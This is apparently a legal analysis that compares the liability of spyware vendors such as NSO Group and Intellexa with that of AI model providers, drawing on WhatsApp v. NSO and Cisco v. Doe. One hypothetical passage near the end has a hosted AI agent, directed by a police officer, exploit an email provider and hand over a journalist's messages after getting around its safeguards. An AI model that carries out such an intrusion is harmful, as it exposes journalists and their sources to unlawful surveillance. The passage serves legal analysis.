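# Spyware vendor lawsuits and the liability of AI model providers

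## How spyware and AI models reach their customers

Spyware vendors sell tools for secretly breaking into phones or computers. Their customers are usually governments. The best-known vendor is NSO Group, an Israeli company whose product Pegasus can copy a phone's messages and photos, report its location and switch on its microphone. Intellexa makes a rival product called Predator. Researchers have repeatedly found traces of both tools on the phones of journalists and activists, though NSO says its customers pursue terrorists and serious criminals. WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 and won a ruling in December 2024 that the company had broken US and Californian anti-hacking law, as Lubin recounts in *Unpacking WhatsApp’s Legal Triumph Over NSO Group* (2025). Four people, three of them linked to Intellexa, went on trial in Greece over Predator attacks there. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University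 of Toronto, keeps a list of such lawsuits and complaints.

Like spyware vendors, model providers, the companies that develop AI models and give others access to them, license powerful tools to customers whose conduct they do not fully control, including armies and police forces. No spyware ruling decides when a model provider is liable. The spyware cases apply to AI only by analogy, and that analogy can only be as strong as the similarity between the two businesses.

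Suppose a police agency licenses a tool to investigate drug traffickers, and an officer uses it against a journalist who writes about bribery in the force. If the tool is spyware, the officer enters her phone number and reads her messages. If it is an AI model, the officer gives it her articles and call records the police already hold, and asks it to work out who her sources are. The agency has wronged her in both cases, but is the company that supplied the tool also liable?

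The spyware half of the example has happened many times. Someone used Predator to target the phone of the Greek investigative journalist Thanasis Koukakis in 2020 and 2021, and Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) uses leaked company files to tie the attack to Intellexa. Amnesty's *Angola* (2026) documents a Predator attack on a prominent journalist there, and The Record, a cybersecurity news site, lists two Serbian journalists among recent Pegasus targets.

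One large difference between spyware and general-purpose AI models is that spyware is built solely to get past a phone's defences. Even police with a valid warrant are breaking into a phone when they use it, though the law permits them to. A general-purpose model drafts letters, translates and writes code, and most of what people do with it is lawful. A spyware vendor can therefore hardly be surprised that a customer hacked a phone, though it may be surprised by whose phone it was. A model provider starts with no such expectation about any given customer. Spyware still has lawful uses. Lubin, who calls NSO "terrible", also says it is undisputed that lawful hacking tools are useful to the police.

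### What a spyware vendor sells

Intellexa's *Predator Premium National System* (2021), a commercial proposal to a government agency, offered a system that could monitor 20 phones at once and infect 400 in all for €13.6 million. The price covered only phones inside the customer's country with local SIM cards; foreign numbers cost extra. Intellexa's staff would install everything at the customer's site, train up to ten people and give operational as well as technical support around the clock. They would also hold quarterly sessions that included redacted "mission debriefs". After the first year, support cost a quarter of the contract price annually.

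Amnesty International's *Inside Pegasus* (2026), which draws on NSO documents that emerged in the WhatsApp case, describes an attack from the customer's side. An operator at the customer agency opens a case on a dashboard and enters a phone number. Pegasus then probes the phone to identify its operating system, network and apps. It also checks the number's country code and the phone's current location against the customer's licence. The operator approves the attempt, but the software picks the exploit, the code that takes advantage of a flaw in the phone. If the attempt succeeds, the phone's contents travel through a chain of anonymous servers to storage on the customer's premises.

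The customer chooses the target, but NSO does much of the remaining work. It writes the exploits, runs the anonymous servers and registers the accounts that deliver the attack, with a separate set for each customer. It also runs a centre that monitors customers' systems for faults and signs of exposure. Any update from Apple or Google can close the flaw that an exploit depends on, and NSO must then find another. Amnesty International concludes that Pegasus cannot run without NSO's continuing involvement.

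NSO Group, by contrast, wrote in its *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023) that it does not operate Pegasus and has no real-time view of the people its customers investigate. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Nobody disputes that the customer enters the number, and NSO told customers in its product documents that support staff could see security alerts but no data about targets. The dispute is over whether running the delivery servers amounts to operating Pegasus.

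Other vendors divide the work differently, at least on paper. Intellexa's 2021 proposal left the customer to provide and manage the internet domains, cloud services and anonymous servers, which would seem to put the vendor further from the attack than NSO. Yet in a leaked training video from mid-2023, an Intellexa instructor uses an ordinary remote-desktop program to log in to a live customer system and scrolls through the record of a failed attack on a phone in Kazakhstan. The program's control panel listed at least ten apparent customers. Amnesty International cautions that the video does not prove Intellexa had such access to every client or at all times, and Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, replied through a lawyer that he had never "operated any cyber system in Greece or anywhere else". Still, a court that read only the sales documents would not have learned of the remote access.

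Spyware sales can require approval from the exporting country. Israel's defence export agency must license each sale of NSO's Pegasus. The agency makes its own assessment of the customer and, according to NSO, has refused several applications. NSO then configures each system to match the export licence and the contract, and the customer cannot change these settings. Intellexa also made delivery conditional on clearance from European authorities where the rules required it.

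The second set is contractual. By 2023 NSO's customers generally had to promise to use the product only against terrorism and serious crime as the agreement defined them, to obtain any warrants their own law required, and not to target people for their political opinions. They also had to report misuse and cooperate with NSO's inquiries or face suspension. NSO reports 19 investigations since 2021, and says it suspended or dropped six customers in two years, which cost it $57 million in revenue.

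Those are the company's own figures, and at least one older contract restricted the customer much less. Vice's *NSO’s Spying Contract Doesn’t Limit Use of its Hacking Tools* examined a 2015 agreement with Ghana's communications authority and found that it did not limit use to cases of terrorism or crime. It required the customer only to obtain permits and to use the system internally for its intended purpose. NSO answered that every contract with its "actual customers" contains the restriction. Even with the restriction, enforcement is weak, as NSO admits, because a private company can demand only so much of a sovereign government. Pegasus keeps a log of each operator's actions that the customer cannot delete, but NSO reads it only with the customer's permission. Most allegations of misuse have come to NSO from journalists and civil society groups.

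### Three ways to supply a model

A hosted model runs on servers its provider controls, and customers reach it over a network, so the provider can check or refuse each request and can cut a customer off. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes such an arrangement with the US defence department, now called the Department of War. The model stays in the cloud, OpenAI runs the safety filters and can update them, and some of its engineers with security clearance work alongside the government. The department may use the model for "all lawful purposes", subject to stated limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. Anthropic showed that a provider can cut off access when it suspended two of its models for all customers on June 12, 2026, after a US government directive restricting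 foreigners' access. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) cites this episode as a reason for organisations to avoid depending on an outside provider.

A provider can instead hand the model over to run on servers that belong to the customer or its contractor. The clearest description of this arrangement comes from a lawsuit over the Pentagon's decision to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. The company had refused to lift its bans on using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The government argued in part that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, found that it could not. Once Claude is running in the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. A monitor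 inside the government version scores prompts for risk, but it cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The judge called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". The ordinary commercial version, unlike this one, has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. The government had offered no evidence against this account of the technology, though Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that it was likely to appeal.

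The same order makes it harder to separate single-purpose from general-purpose tools. By January 2026 the policy for military users permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, not all of which the commercial policy allowed. A general-purpose model is still general-purpose after such a change, but a provider that adapts its model and terms to an intelligence customer has a better idea of what that customer will do with the model. To that extent, its position is more like a spyware vendor's.

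The third route is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the provider's involvement. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that the developer of such a model can no longer withdraw access, monitor use or moderate it. Users can remove the built-in safeguards relatively easily, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats release as irreversible. A police agency that downloads an open-weight model may have no dealings with its developer beyond the licence.

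A cloud company may still be able to monitor how an open-weight model is used. The largest of these models need a lot of hardware; the Chinese developer Moonshot recommends 64 or more AI chips for its Kimi K3. Most customers will therefore rent such a model from a cloud company. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) discusses a letter pointing out that cloud companies can verify who these customers are and log what they do. The developer is then no longer involved, and the cloud company is in much the same position as a provider that hosts its own model.

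| | Who runs the software | Who can see its use | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pegasus | The customer runs the dashboard; NSO runs the delivery servers | The customer; NSO receives technical alerts | The customer; NSO, by suspending the licence or ending support |
| Hosted model | The provider | The customer; the provider, within the limits of contract and design | The customer or the provider |
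| Model on the customer's servers | The customer or its contractor | The customer or its contractor | The customer or its contractor; the provider can only withhold new versions |
| Open-weight model | Whoever downloads it, or a cloud company | The user, and the cloud company if there is one | The same; nobody can recall the copies |

Pegasus does not exactly fit any of the three arrangements for AI models. The customer has the dashboard, as it would an installed model, but the vendor maintains part of the system, as the provider of a hosted model does.

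### The legal terms

A claim against a supplier can be for direct or secondary liability. Direct liability covers the supplier's own unlawful acts. If the vendor's staff sent the attack to the journalist's phone, the vendor broke in, even if a customer asked it to. Secondary liability covers a part in someone else's unlawful act, such as aiding it or conspiring in it. It could apply if the police broke in with the vendor's help. A secondary claim generally requires that the customer acted unlawfully, so it may fail if the police had a valid warrant and kept to it.

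Cases also differ in who brings them. In a civil case, such as WhatsApp's against NSO, the injured person or company sues, usually for money or a court order to stop the conduct. In the United States, it normally has to show that its claims are more likely true than not. In a criminal case, such as the Greek trial, the state prosecutes and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and a convicted defendant may go to prison. The same act can lead to both kinds of case, and the main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), allows both.

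Suppliers also differ in their state of mind. A supplier has knowledge of misuse if it is aware that the customer is committing it or is practically certain to commit it. It has intent if it is trying to bring the misuse about. A vendor that reads a credible report that the agency hacked the journalist, and renews the licence for the fee, has knowledge, though it may not care whether anyone reads her messages. A vendor that designs a package for the agency to track hostile reporters has intent. The two categories can overlap, since some legal systems let a court infer intent from knowledge that misuse was practically certain.

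A supplier's knowledge of misuse also varies in how specific it is. NSO Group has acknowledged that even rigorous vetting cannot guarantee that every customer will use its product properly, and any large model provider would have to concede the same about its own users. Knowing that a particular agency is about to target a particular journalist is far more specific. A supplier may learn this only from an outside complaint or from what it can see of the system itself, and how much model providers can see in practice varies widely.

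## The view that a vendor who takes part in a break-in is liable as an intruder

On this view, a spyware vendor that helps carry out a break-in has itself broken in and is liable like any other hacker, even if a customer chose the victim and paid for the work. It also does not matter, on this view, how carefully the vendor vetted that customer. The main ruling in favour of this view is *WhatsApp v. NSO Group*, which Judge Phyllis Hamilton decided in a federal court in California in December 2024.

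### The attack on WhatsApp's users

When two people communicate over WhatsApp, one of the company's signalling servers sets up the connection and a relay server carries the data. NSO reverse-engineered the WhatsApp app and built a modified version, which it named the WhatsApp Installation Server (WIS).

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motions for Summary Judgment, Motion for Sanctions* (2024), the WIS exchanged messages with the target's phone to learn its exact operating system and memory layout. The phone's replies came back through WhatsApp's servers with this information, which an ordinary user of the app cannot get. The WIS also used those servers to send files that caused the phone to install Pegasus without its owner having to click on anything.

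Pegasus attacks of this kind hit about 1,400 phones in April and May 2019. WhatsApp closed the route in May and sued in October. Its lawyers later learned that NSO had built three such routes, according to their filing, described in CyberScoop's *NSO Group used WhatsApp exploits after the messaging app sued*. WhatsApp disabled the first, Heaven, in 2018. NSO used the second, Eden, in the 2019 attacks. It then developed a third, Erised, and used it through WhatsApp until at least May 2020, more than six months after the lawsuit began. In June 2020 NSO argued that WhatsApp needed no injunction because the attacks had stopped in May 2019, according to WhatsApp and Meta's *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Permanent Injunction* (2025).

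WhatsApp and NSO disagree about how much of the break-in NSO carried out. WhatsApp's lawyers argued that the customer only had to enter a phone number and press "Install", and that NSO's system did everything else. They quoted NSO's admission that this work was "a matter for NSO and the system to take care of". NSO's spokesman, Gil Lanier, repeated the company's position that only its clients operate the system.

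Hamilton never ruled on who operated Pegasus, and her reading of the law did not require her to. Her own wording varies. In 2024 she described the WIS as something that let NSO's clients send the files. In her 2025 *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction, Motion for Remittitur or New Trial* for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, she wrote that NSO had used the modified app to install its software on people's phones. Two months later, in a passage quoted in Smalley's *Judge rules that NSO cannot continue to install spyware via WhatsApp*, she again described a tool that "allowed NSO’s clients to surveil Whatsapp’s users".

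### The liability ruling, step by step

Hamilton decided liability by summary judgment, which lets a judge rule without a trial if the parties do not genuinely dispute the important facts. A jury later considered only damages.

WhatsApp relied on two offences in the CFAA. Section (a)(2) applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, or exceeds authorized access, and so obtains information from a protected computer. Protected computers include those used in interstate or foreign communication, even if they are abroad. Under section (a)(4), the intruder must intend to defraud and must obtain something of value.

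Because anyone with a WhatsApp account may send messages through its servers, Hamilton had held earlier in the case that sending spyware in those messages did not by itself mean NSO acted without authorization. That left the second possibility, that NSO had exceeded its authorization, which the CFAA defines as using authorized access to a computer to obtain or alter information in it that one is not entitled to obtain or alter.

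NSO built its main argument on this definition. It argued that it had used WhatsApp's servers as any user might, and that any information came from the targets' phones. If the definition requires the information to be in the computer that the intruder had permission to use, NSO had not exceeded its access to the servers. WhatsApp replied that section (a)(2) covers information from "any protected computer", which includes phones. Neither side could cite a case that settled the point, and Hamilton did not settle it either. She found it sufficient that the WIS had obtained details of each phone's operating system and memory through WhatsApp's servers.

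This may be the weakest step in the ruling, because Hamilton did not explain why the details, which originated on the phones and only passed through the servers, count as information "in" a server. An appeals court that adopted NSO's reading of the definition would have to decide whether passing through is enough.

The judge dealt with intent in one sentence, finding that NSO's redesign of Pegasus to evade detection after WhatsApp first fixed the flaw was "enough to prove intent". A company that works around a fix can hardly claim it thought it had permission. The inference was about access to WhatsApp's systems, so it did not depend on whether NSO knew who the 1,400 people were or why its customers wanted to watch them. Central to NSO's defense of its business is that it vets its customers and does not know whom they target, but neither point helps against a claim of this kind.

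NSO also argued that its government clients, not NSO, had obtained the information. Hamilton wrote in a parenthesis that this argument was "fully addressed by section (b) which assigns liability to co-conspirators". When she returned to it two pages later, she only cited the same provision.

Section 1030(b) applies to anyone who attempts one of the offences in subsection (a) or conspires, meaning agrees with others, to commit one. Under this reasoning, NSO is liable no matter who operated Pegasus. If NSO's own system took the information, NSO is directly liable. If the customers took it, NSO is secondarily liable because it had agreed with them that they would. Customers left the method to NSO, so some of them may not have known that WhatsApp was involved and could not have agreed to misuse its servers. This does not help NSO, because NSO itself decided to go through WhatsApp.

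Hamilton's order would have been more useful to later courts if it had discussed conspiracy more fully. She did not identify the agreement or name a customer that was party to it, and she did not discuss whether a foreign police force or intelligence service had committed an offence under the CFAA. The facts may well have been enough to show a conspiracy, since a licence to infect phones closely resembles an agreement to infect them. But the order contains no test for when a sale becomes a conspiracy, so a supplier with a looser relationship to its customers could argue that its own sales did not.

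Having governments as customers did not protect NSO from liability. Its claim to share their sovereign immunity had failed earlier in the case. The CFAA's exemption for lawfully authorised investigations covers only American law enforcement and intelligence agencies, and Hamilton had already found that NSO had not made even an initial showing that the exemption applied to any of the victims.

WhatsApp also tried to rely on section (a)(6), which prohibits trafficking in passwords and similar information. Hamilton refused to consider it because WhatsApp had left it out of its complaint. Of the provisions raised, this one is closest to a ban on supply itself, and a ruling on it might have further clarified what vendors may sell.

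The other two claims were simpler. The California Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act is the state's counterpart to the CFAA, but it also requires that the intruder unlawfully access a computer in California. Some of WhatsApp's relay servers are there, and NSO's code passed through them 43 times in May 2019. Hamilton found NSO liable for the same reasons as under the CFAA.

The contract claim covered making the tool as well as using it. Under WhatsApp's terms of service, users may not reverse-engineer the app, send harmful code through it or collect other users' information. NSO did not dispute that it must have reverse-engineered or decompiled the app to build the WIS. It argued that there was no evidence it had accepted the terms, and that it might have done the work before accepting them. Hamilton answered that nobody can create a WhatsApp account without agreeing to the terms,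 and that common sense suggested NSO needed access to the app before it could take it apart. She also rejected the argument that clients operated Pegasus. That argument is weakest on reverse-engineering, which NSO had to do before any customer had a WIS to use.

### How much depended on the missing source code

Hamilton's ruling against NSO appears relevant even to a vendor that cooperates with the court, because her findings mostly do not support reading it as a penalty for withholding evidence. She did sanction NSO for not producing the Pegasus source code in a form that WhatsApp's lawyers could use in California.

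A judge may respond to such conduct by entering judgment against the disobedient party outright. Hamilton thought this might be reasonable but preferred a milder sanction, and said she would consider the harsher one only if WhatsApp could not prove its claims without it. She never needed to, and the only fact she deemed established as a sanction was that NSO had deliberately used WhatsApp's servers in California.

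| Finding | Main basis | Part played by the withheld evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Power to hear the case | 43 transmissions through Californian servers | A sanction added that NSO chose those servers on purpose |
| CFAA | NSO's acknowledgement of what the WIS did, and its redesign after WhatsApp's fix | No sanction |
| Answer to the defence that customers ran Pegasus | Section 1030(b) | No sanction |
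| California statute | The CFAA findings and the Californian relay servers | A sanction supplied intent to target California, in case the statute requires it |
| Contract | The terms of service and NSO's undisputed reverse engineering | No formal sanction, but Hamilton held missing evidence about NSO's accounts against it |

The sanction mattered most for personal jurisdiction, a court's power over a particular defendant, which depends on the defendant's links to the place where the court sits. Even on that question, Hamilton had first concluded that the 43 transmissions supported jurisdiction. She reasoned similarly in December 2025, when she refused to suspend the injunction. She wrote that the undisputed evidence showed NSO had gone far beyond its authorised use of WhatsApp, even "based only on the limited discovery provided by defendants". Discovery is the exchange of evidence before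 trial.

WhatsApp had also asked for a sanction over how NSO's customers used Pegasus. If Hamilton had granted it, there might now be a formal finding about what NSO and its customers each did, although it would have been imposed on NSO as a punishment. She made no such finding, so the question that matters most for other suppliers remains open, partly because NSO withheld evidence and partly because the judge did not need to answer it.

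A vendor that handed over its code in discovery could contest the claim that it deliberately chose Californian servers, and perhaps the date on which it accepted WhatsApp's terms. The CFAA claim would be harder to contest, because Hamilton relied on conduct that NSO acknowledged.

### From $167 million to $4 million

Eight jurors then decided what NSO owed, returning their verdict on May 6, 2025, as Villegas Bravo recounts in *When Courts Reach the Merits Spyware Loses* (2025). They awarded WhatsApp and its parent company, Meta, $444,719 in compensation, the full amount the companies had asked for. They also found that NSO had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and added $167,254,000 in punitive damages, about 376 times the compensation.

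The compensation covered WhatsApp's loss, not any harm to the people whose phones Pegasus entered, who were not parties to the case. Hamilton had excluded their identities and occupations from the trial, so the jury could not consider that some might be journalists or activists.

NSO asked for a new trial or a smaller award. The US Constitution forbids grossly excessive punitive damages, and courts test an award by looking at how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of punishment to harm, and the civil penalties in comparable cases. Hamilton found that the first factor cut both ways and the third was of little use, which left the ratio. There she followed *Riley v. Volkswagen*, a 2022 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California:

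- Where the economic damages are significant and the conduct is "not particularly egregious", punitive damages may be up to four times the compensation.
- Where the damages are significant and the conduct is "more egregious", they may be up to nine times.
- A higher ratio is possible only where the damages are insignificant and the conduct is "particularly egregious".

Hamilton thought that $444,719 was fairly insignificant to a company as large as Meta, though she acknowledged that the Ninth Circuit had never approved judging the sum by the company's size. This did not affect the outcome, because she was unwilling to call NSO's conduct particularly egregious when there had "not yet been enough cases involving unlawful electronic surveillance in the smartphone era". She added that society might come to a shared view of such conduct over time, and that other courts might then allow larger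 awards.

The ceiling was therefore nine times $444,719, or $4,002,471. Hamilton allowed the full amount because the intrusions were repeated, deliberate and covert, and because NSO had designed workarounds for WhatsApp's fixes. NSO owed $4,447,190 in total, including the compensation.

That is a modest sum in this business. In a 2021 proposal, Intellexa priced a single Predator system at more than three times as much. The total is low mainly because the compensation was low. Under the same cap, a plaintiff who lost $10 million could receive $90 million in punitive damages. Hamilton's remark about the shortage of cases also means that NSO benefited from being one of the first vendors to reach this stage. The first model provider to lose a case of this kind might ask for the same leniency.

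### The injunction and the appeal

The injunction, a court order to stop the conduct, threatened NSO more than the damages did. NSO told the court that the injunction could force it out of business.

To get a permanent injunction, WhatsApp had to show an injury that money could not repair, that the balance of hardships favoured it, and that the order would not harm the public interest. Hamilton reasoned that WhatsApp sells privacy as part of its service, through encryption that lets only the sender and recipient read a message. Covert access to those messages defeats the purpose of the service and injures the company as well as its users. She also saw a clear risk that NSO would repeat its conduct. Tamir Gazneli, NSO's vice-president of research and development, had said "This is our business" when testifying in 2024 about whether it still invested in getting around WhatsApp's security measures.

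NSO replied that governments use Pegasus to catch criminals and terrorists. Its evidence was largely newspaper articles. Because NSO objected to WhatsApp using newspaper articles about misuse, Hamilton disregarded both sides' articles. She found no evidence that anyone had used Pegasus for law enforcement inside the United States. She also noted that the US government had put NSO on a trade blacklist in 2021 for supplying spyware that foreign governments used against journalists, activists and officials.

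The final order of November 12, 2025 bars NSO from creating WhatsApp accounts, developing software that interacts with the service or collecting data from it without WhatsApp's consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *NSO Group Set to Be Blocked From WhatsApp Over Phone Hacking* (2025). In her October decision, Hamilton had also approved a ban on reverse-engineering the app and a requirement to delete code related to it. She narrowed WhatsApp's draft injunction to protect only WhatsApp, not Meta's other services, and to exclude NSO's state customers. She also removed a ban on using the platform for "illegal purposes" because it only required NSO to obey the law. In October 2026 she declined to hold NSO in contempt of the injunction, as Smalley reported in *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (2026).

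These terms restrict making the tool as well as using it. WhatsApp and Meta had argued for this on a ground that did not depend on NSO being the operator. They said that even if the customers were responsible for the attacks, continuing to deal in a product that breaks the law would induce those customers to break it, and the harm to WhatsApp would be the same. They based this argument on a 2009 case that Apple won against Psystar. Hamilton did not take up the argument, which is closer to a theory of liability for encouraging others than to one about intruders.

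NSO appealed against the rulings on liability, the injunction and damages, and the case is now No. 25-7380 in the Ninth Circuit. It also asked Hamilton to suspend the injunction during the appeal. According to CyberScoop's *NSO Group argues WhatsApp injunction threatens existence, future U.S. government work*, NSO argued that it would have to destroy code it could never recover, while its competitors carried on as before. It added that the injunction would prevent the FBI from licensing any existing version of Pegasus, even though the CFAA exempts American law enforcement. NSO also objected that the order seemed to ban collecting WhatsApp messages from a phone even by a method that never touched WhatsApp's servers.

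The last objection is the most important for the intruder view. Hamilton found NSO liable for what it did through WhatsApp's servers. An order that also covers software reading messages on the phone itself would go further than the break-in she found. She partly answered this in her October decision, reasoning that a court may forbid otherwise lawful acts to prevent unlawful ones from being repeated, and that WhatsApp is harmed whenever someone defeats its encryption. Whether that justifies such a wide ban is a separate question from whether NSO was an intruder in 2019, and the appeals court could agree with Hamilton on only one of them.

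Hamilton refused the suspension in December 2025, writing that NSO had not made a strong showing that it was likely to win on liability. But she paused the order for up to 45 days so that NSO could ask the appeals court to step in.

Outside groups have since filed briefs supporting WhatsApp. The Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026) argues that companies involved in developing and deploying spyware to access devices without authorization can be liable under the CFAA. The digital rights group Access Now (2026) and ten other organisations defended the injunction, arguing that it protects journalists, activists and national security.

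In August 2026 the parties were still arguing about legal fees. NSO argued that the court should cancel the fee award if NSO wins on the contract claim, the injunction or the punitive damages, according to MLex's *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation* (2026). WhatsApp argued that it keeps the full fees as long as its claim under the California statute survives.

A reversal on punitive damages would not affect the intruder view. But a ruling that NSO never exceeded its authorized access would weaken it considerably, because the conspiracy provision covers only conspiracies to commit an offence under subsection (a).

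### When a model provider's servers carry out the attack

A model provider most resembles NSO when it hosts a model that works as an agent, carrying out a multi-step task with software tools that also run on the provider's servers.

Suppose a foreign police officer wants to find a journalist's sources. He gives an AI model her email address and tells it to get into her account. The model finds a weakness in the email company's system, writes code to exploit it and sends the code from its provider's servers. When the first attempt fails, the model tries another way, then gives him her messages. The officer has done about as much as an NSO customer who enters a phone number and presses "Install".

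Most of the steps in Hamilton's reasoning have a counterpart here. The provider's computers entered the system of the journalist's email company and took information they had no permission to take. If the provider answers that the officer did it, the email company can rely on section 1030(b), as long as it can show an agreement. The provider would also find it harder than NSO to argue that only the customer obtained anything. Pegasus sends what it collects to the customer's own storage, but a hosted model has to process the stolen messages on the provider's servers before the officer can read them.

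The provider has a good argument that its case is different because NSO designed the attack itself. NSO's engineers reverse-engineered WhatsApp and built a tool to get past its defences, and when WhatsApp closed one route, they built another. Hamilton inferred intent from that work. The provider's engineers may never have thought about the email company, and the attack did not exist until the officer asked for it. The CFAA offences require someone to access a computer intentionally, and it is hard to find that intent in a company whose machines followed a customer's instructions without its knowledge. Otherwise any cloud company would be liable as an intruder when a hacker rented one of its servers for an attack. An agreement is also hard to find if the provider's terms forbid hacking and it makes a real effort to enforce them.

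I think the reply succeeds for a general-purpose model whose safeguards the officer got around.

A provider would have a much weaker defence if it had trained a version of its model for offensive hacking, licensed that version to a police force for that purpose and retrained it each time a target repaired a flaw. The provider would then have worked around other companies' fixes much as NSO did, and Hamilton treated such work as proof of intent.

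If the model runs on the customer's own servers, or the customer has downloaded an open-weight model, the provider's computers do not enter anyone else's system. The argument for direct liability is then much weaker, and anyone suing under the CFAA would have to prove that the provider and the police force had agreed on the break-in.

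## The view that a supplier answers only for misuse it meant to bring about

A supplier that takes no part in a break-in can still be sued for helping the customer who does. Suppliers argue that they should be liable for that help only if they meant the misuse to happen, and not merely because they knew some customers would abuse the product or failed to stop them. The best support for this view comes from four US Supreme Court decisions from 2023 to 2026, none of which was about spyware or AI models. The most recent, *Cisco v. Doe*, was not about intent either, though it may do more than the others to protect American companies that sell to foreign governments.

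### Cisco and the Golden Shield

Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese Communist Party outlawed in 1999, sued the American technology company Cisco Systems and two of its executives in 2011. They alleged that Cisco had built surveillance systems that Chinese officials used to find, arrest and torture them.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor summarised the allegations in her dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026). The Chinese Communist Party wanted a nationwide system, the Golden Shield, to track Falun Gong members online. Chinese engineers lacked the expertise to build it, so the party invited American companies to submit designs. Cisco allegedly advertised its products in China as useful for the *douzheng*, or violent struggle, against Falun Gong, and called members "viruses" in its internal files. Its engineers in the United States then designed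 a system that identified Falun Gong members by their patterns of internet use. Cisco continued to support and upgrade it, and later added video surveillance with facial recognition.

No court has decided whether any of this is true. The case never reached trial because the two sides spent 15 years arguing over whether the law gave the plaintiffs a claim.

Most of their claims relied on the Alien Tort Statute (ATS), a 1789 law that lets federal courts hear a foreigner's lawsuit over a tort, or civil wrong, that violates international law. The ATS does not itself give anyone a right to sue, but in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court held that judges could, with great caution, recognise such a right for violations of clearly defined and widely accepted international rules. The Ninth Circuit relied on *Sosa* in 2023 when it let the case against Cisco proceed. It held that international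 law clearly recognises liability for aiding and abetting, that knowing assistance is enough, and that concerns about foreign relations were no reason to refuse the claim. Judge Morgan Christen dissented in part, pointing out that a ruling against Cisco would require finding that China's ruling party and its Ministry of Public Security had violated international law.

On June 23, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that courts may not create any new right to sue under the ATS for violations of international law. She reasoned that such lawsuits always touch on foreign policy and that only Congress should create rights to sue. Where there is no right to sue over a violation, there is also none to sue those who helped with it.

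The Court went further than Cisco needed. It could have barred only claims for aiding and abetting, but a foreign victim of torture can no longer rely on the ATS alone to sue even the torturer.

One plaintiff, a US citizen, had also sued the two executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which makes an individual liable if he "subjects" someone to torture. Barrett held that the Act does not cover aiding and abetting, because Congress did not mention it. She followed *Central Bank of Denver* (1994), in which the Court refused to read civil liability for aiding and abetting into a securities statute that did not mention it. Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, who dissented on the ATS, agreed with this result, though Jackson objected to any rule that Congress must use "magic words". Only Sotomayor would have let the torture claim proceed. She argued that a company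 that equips a torture chamber has subjected people to torture, even if somebody else uses the equipment.

On the ATS, Sotomayor accused the majority of overruling *Sosa* without admitting it. She thought courts could weigh the risk to foreign relations case by case. Here Congress and the executive branch had both condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong, and China had not objected to the lawsuit, though it had objected in an earlier ATS case. Her argument is a good answer to the majority's worry about foreign policy, at least on these facts, but it does not answer the objection that only Congress should create rights to sue. On that objection, she argued that the Congress of 1789 expected judges to find such rights in international law, and that *Sosa* had already settled the point.

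### What the ruling leaves open

The majority never considered what Cisco knew or intended, so the case is not authority that a seller must intend the misuse to be liable. A supplier can cite it only to block particular kinds of claim.

| Claim | Position after *Cisco v. Doe* |
|---|---|
| ATS claim over torture, arbitrary detention or a similar violation | No longer available, against the wrongdoer or the supplier |
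| ATS claim over piracy, safe conducts or the rights of ambassadors | The Court did not revisit its earlier assumption that these claims exist |
| Torture Victim Protection Act claim against a person who tortured or ordered torture | Still available, but not against companies |
| The same claim against a person who only helped | Not available |
| CFAA claim | The Court did not discuss it |
| Claim under state tort law | The Court did not discuss it |
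| Claim under foreign law, brought in a US court | The Court did not discuss it |

A claim under the CFAA avoids the main problem in *Cisco* because Congress gave victims of hacking a right to sue. Section 1030(b) of the CFAA also expressly covers conspiracy, but it does not mention aiding and abetting. A supplier could now argue that this omission rules out liability for aiding and abetting, as a similar omission did under the torture statute. If courts agreed, a plaintiff would have to show that the supplier broke in or agreed with the customer to do so, not just that it helped.

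State tort law may matter more. Batt (2026), in *Supreme Court Decimates Key Remedies for Tech Complicity in Human Rights Abuse*, expects victims to turn to state tort claims and claims under foreign law. She works for Tech Justice Law, a group that sues technology companies, and strongly criticizes the ruling. She notes that in some earlier cases, tort claims that lawyers had added "as an afterthought" survived after the ATS claims failed. In 2024, a Florida jury found Chiquita Brands liable under Colombian law for funding a paramilitary group that had killed the plaintiffs' relatives. State tort law also includes negligence, which does not require intent.

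*Cisco* makes little difference to foreign spyware vendors such as NSO. The Supreme Court had already ruled out ATS claims against foreign corporations in 2018, and it had required a substantial link to the United States even before that. American technology companies were still exposed to these claims, as Batt explains, because their staff can support a foreign government's surveillance without leaving Silicon Valley. Several leading model providers are American technology companies.

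The ruling may also affect settlements. Few ATS plaintiffs won in court, but many obtained settlements, some worth millions of dollars. White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* suggests that such payments may now decrease.

### The civil test for aiding and abetting

If a plaintiff has a right to sue, the court must still decide how much help makes a supplier liable and what the supplier must have known or wanted.

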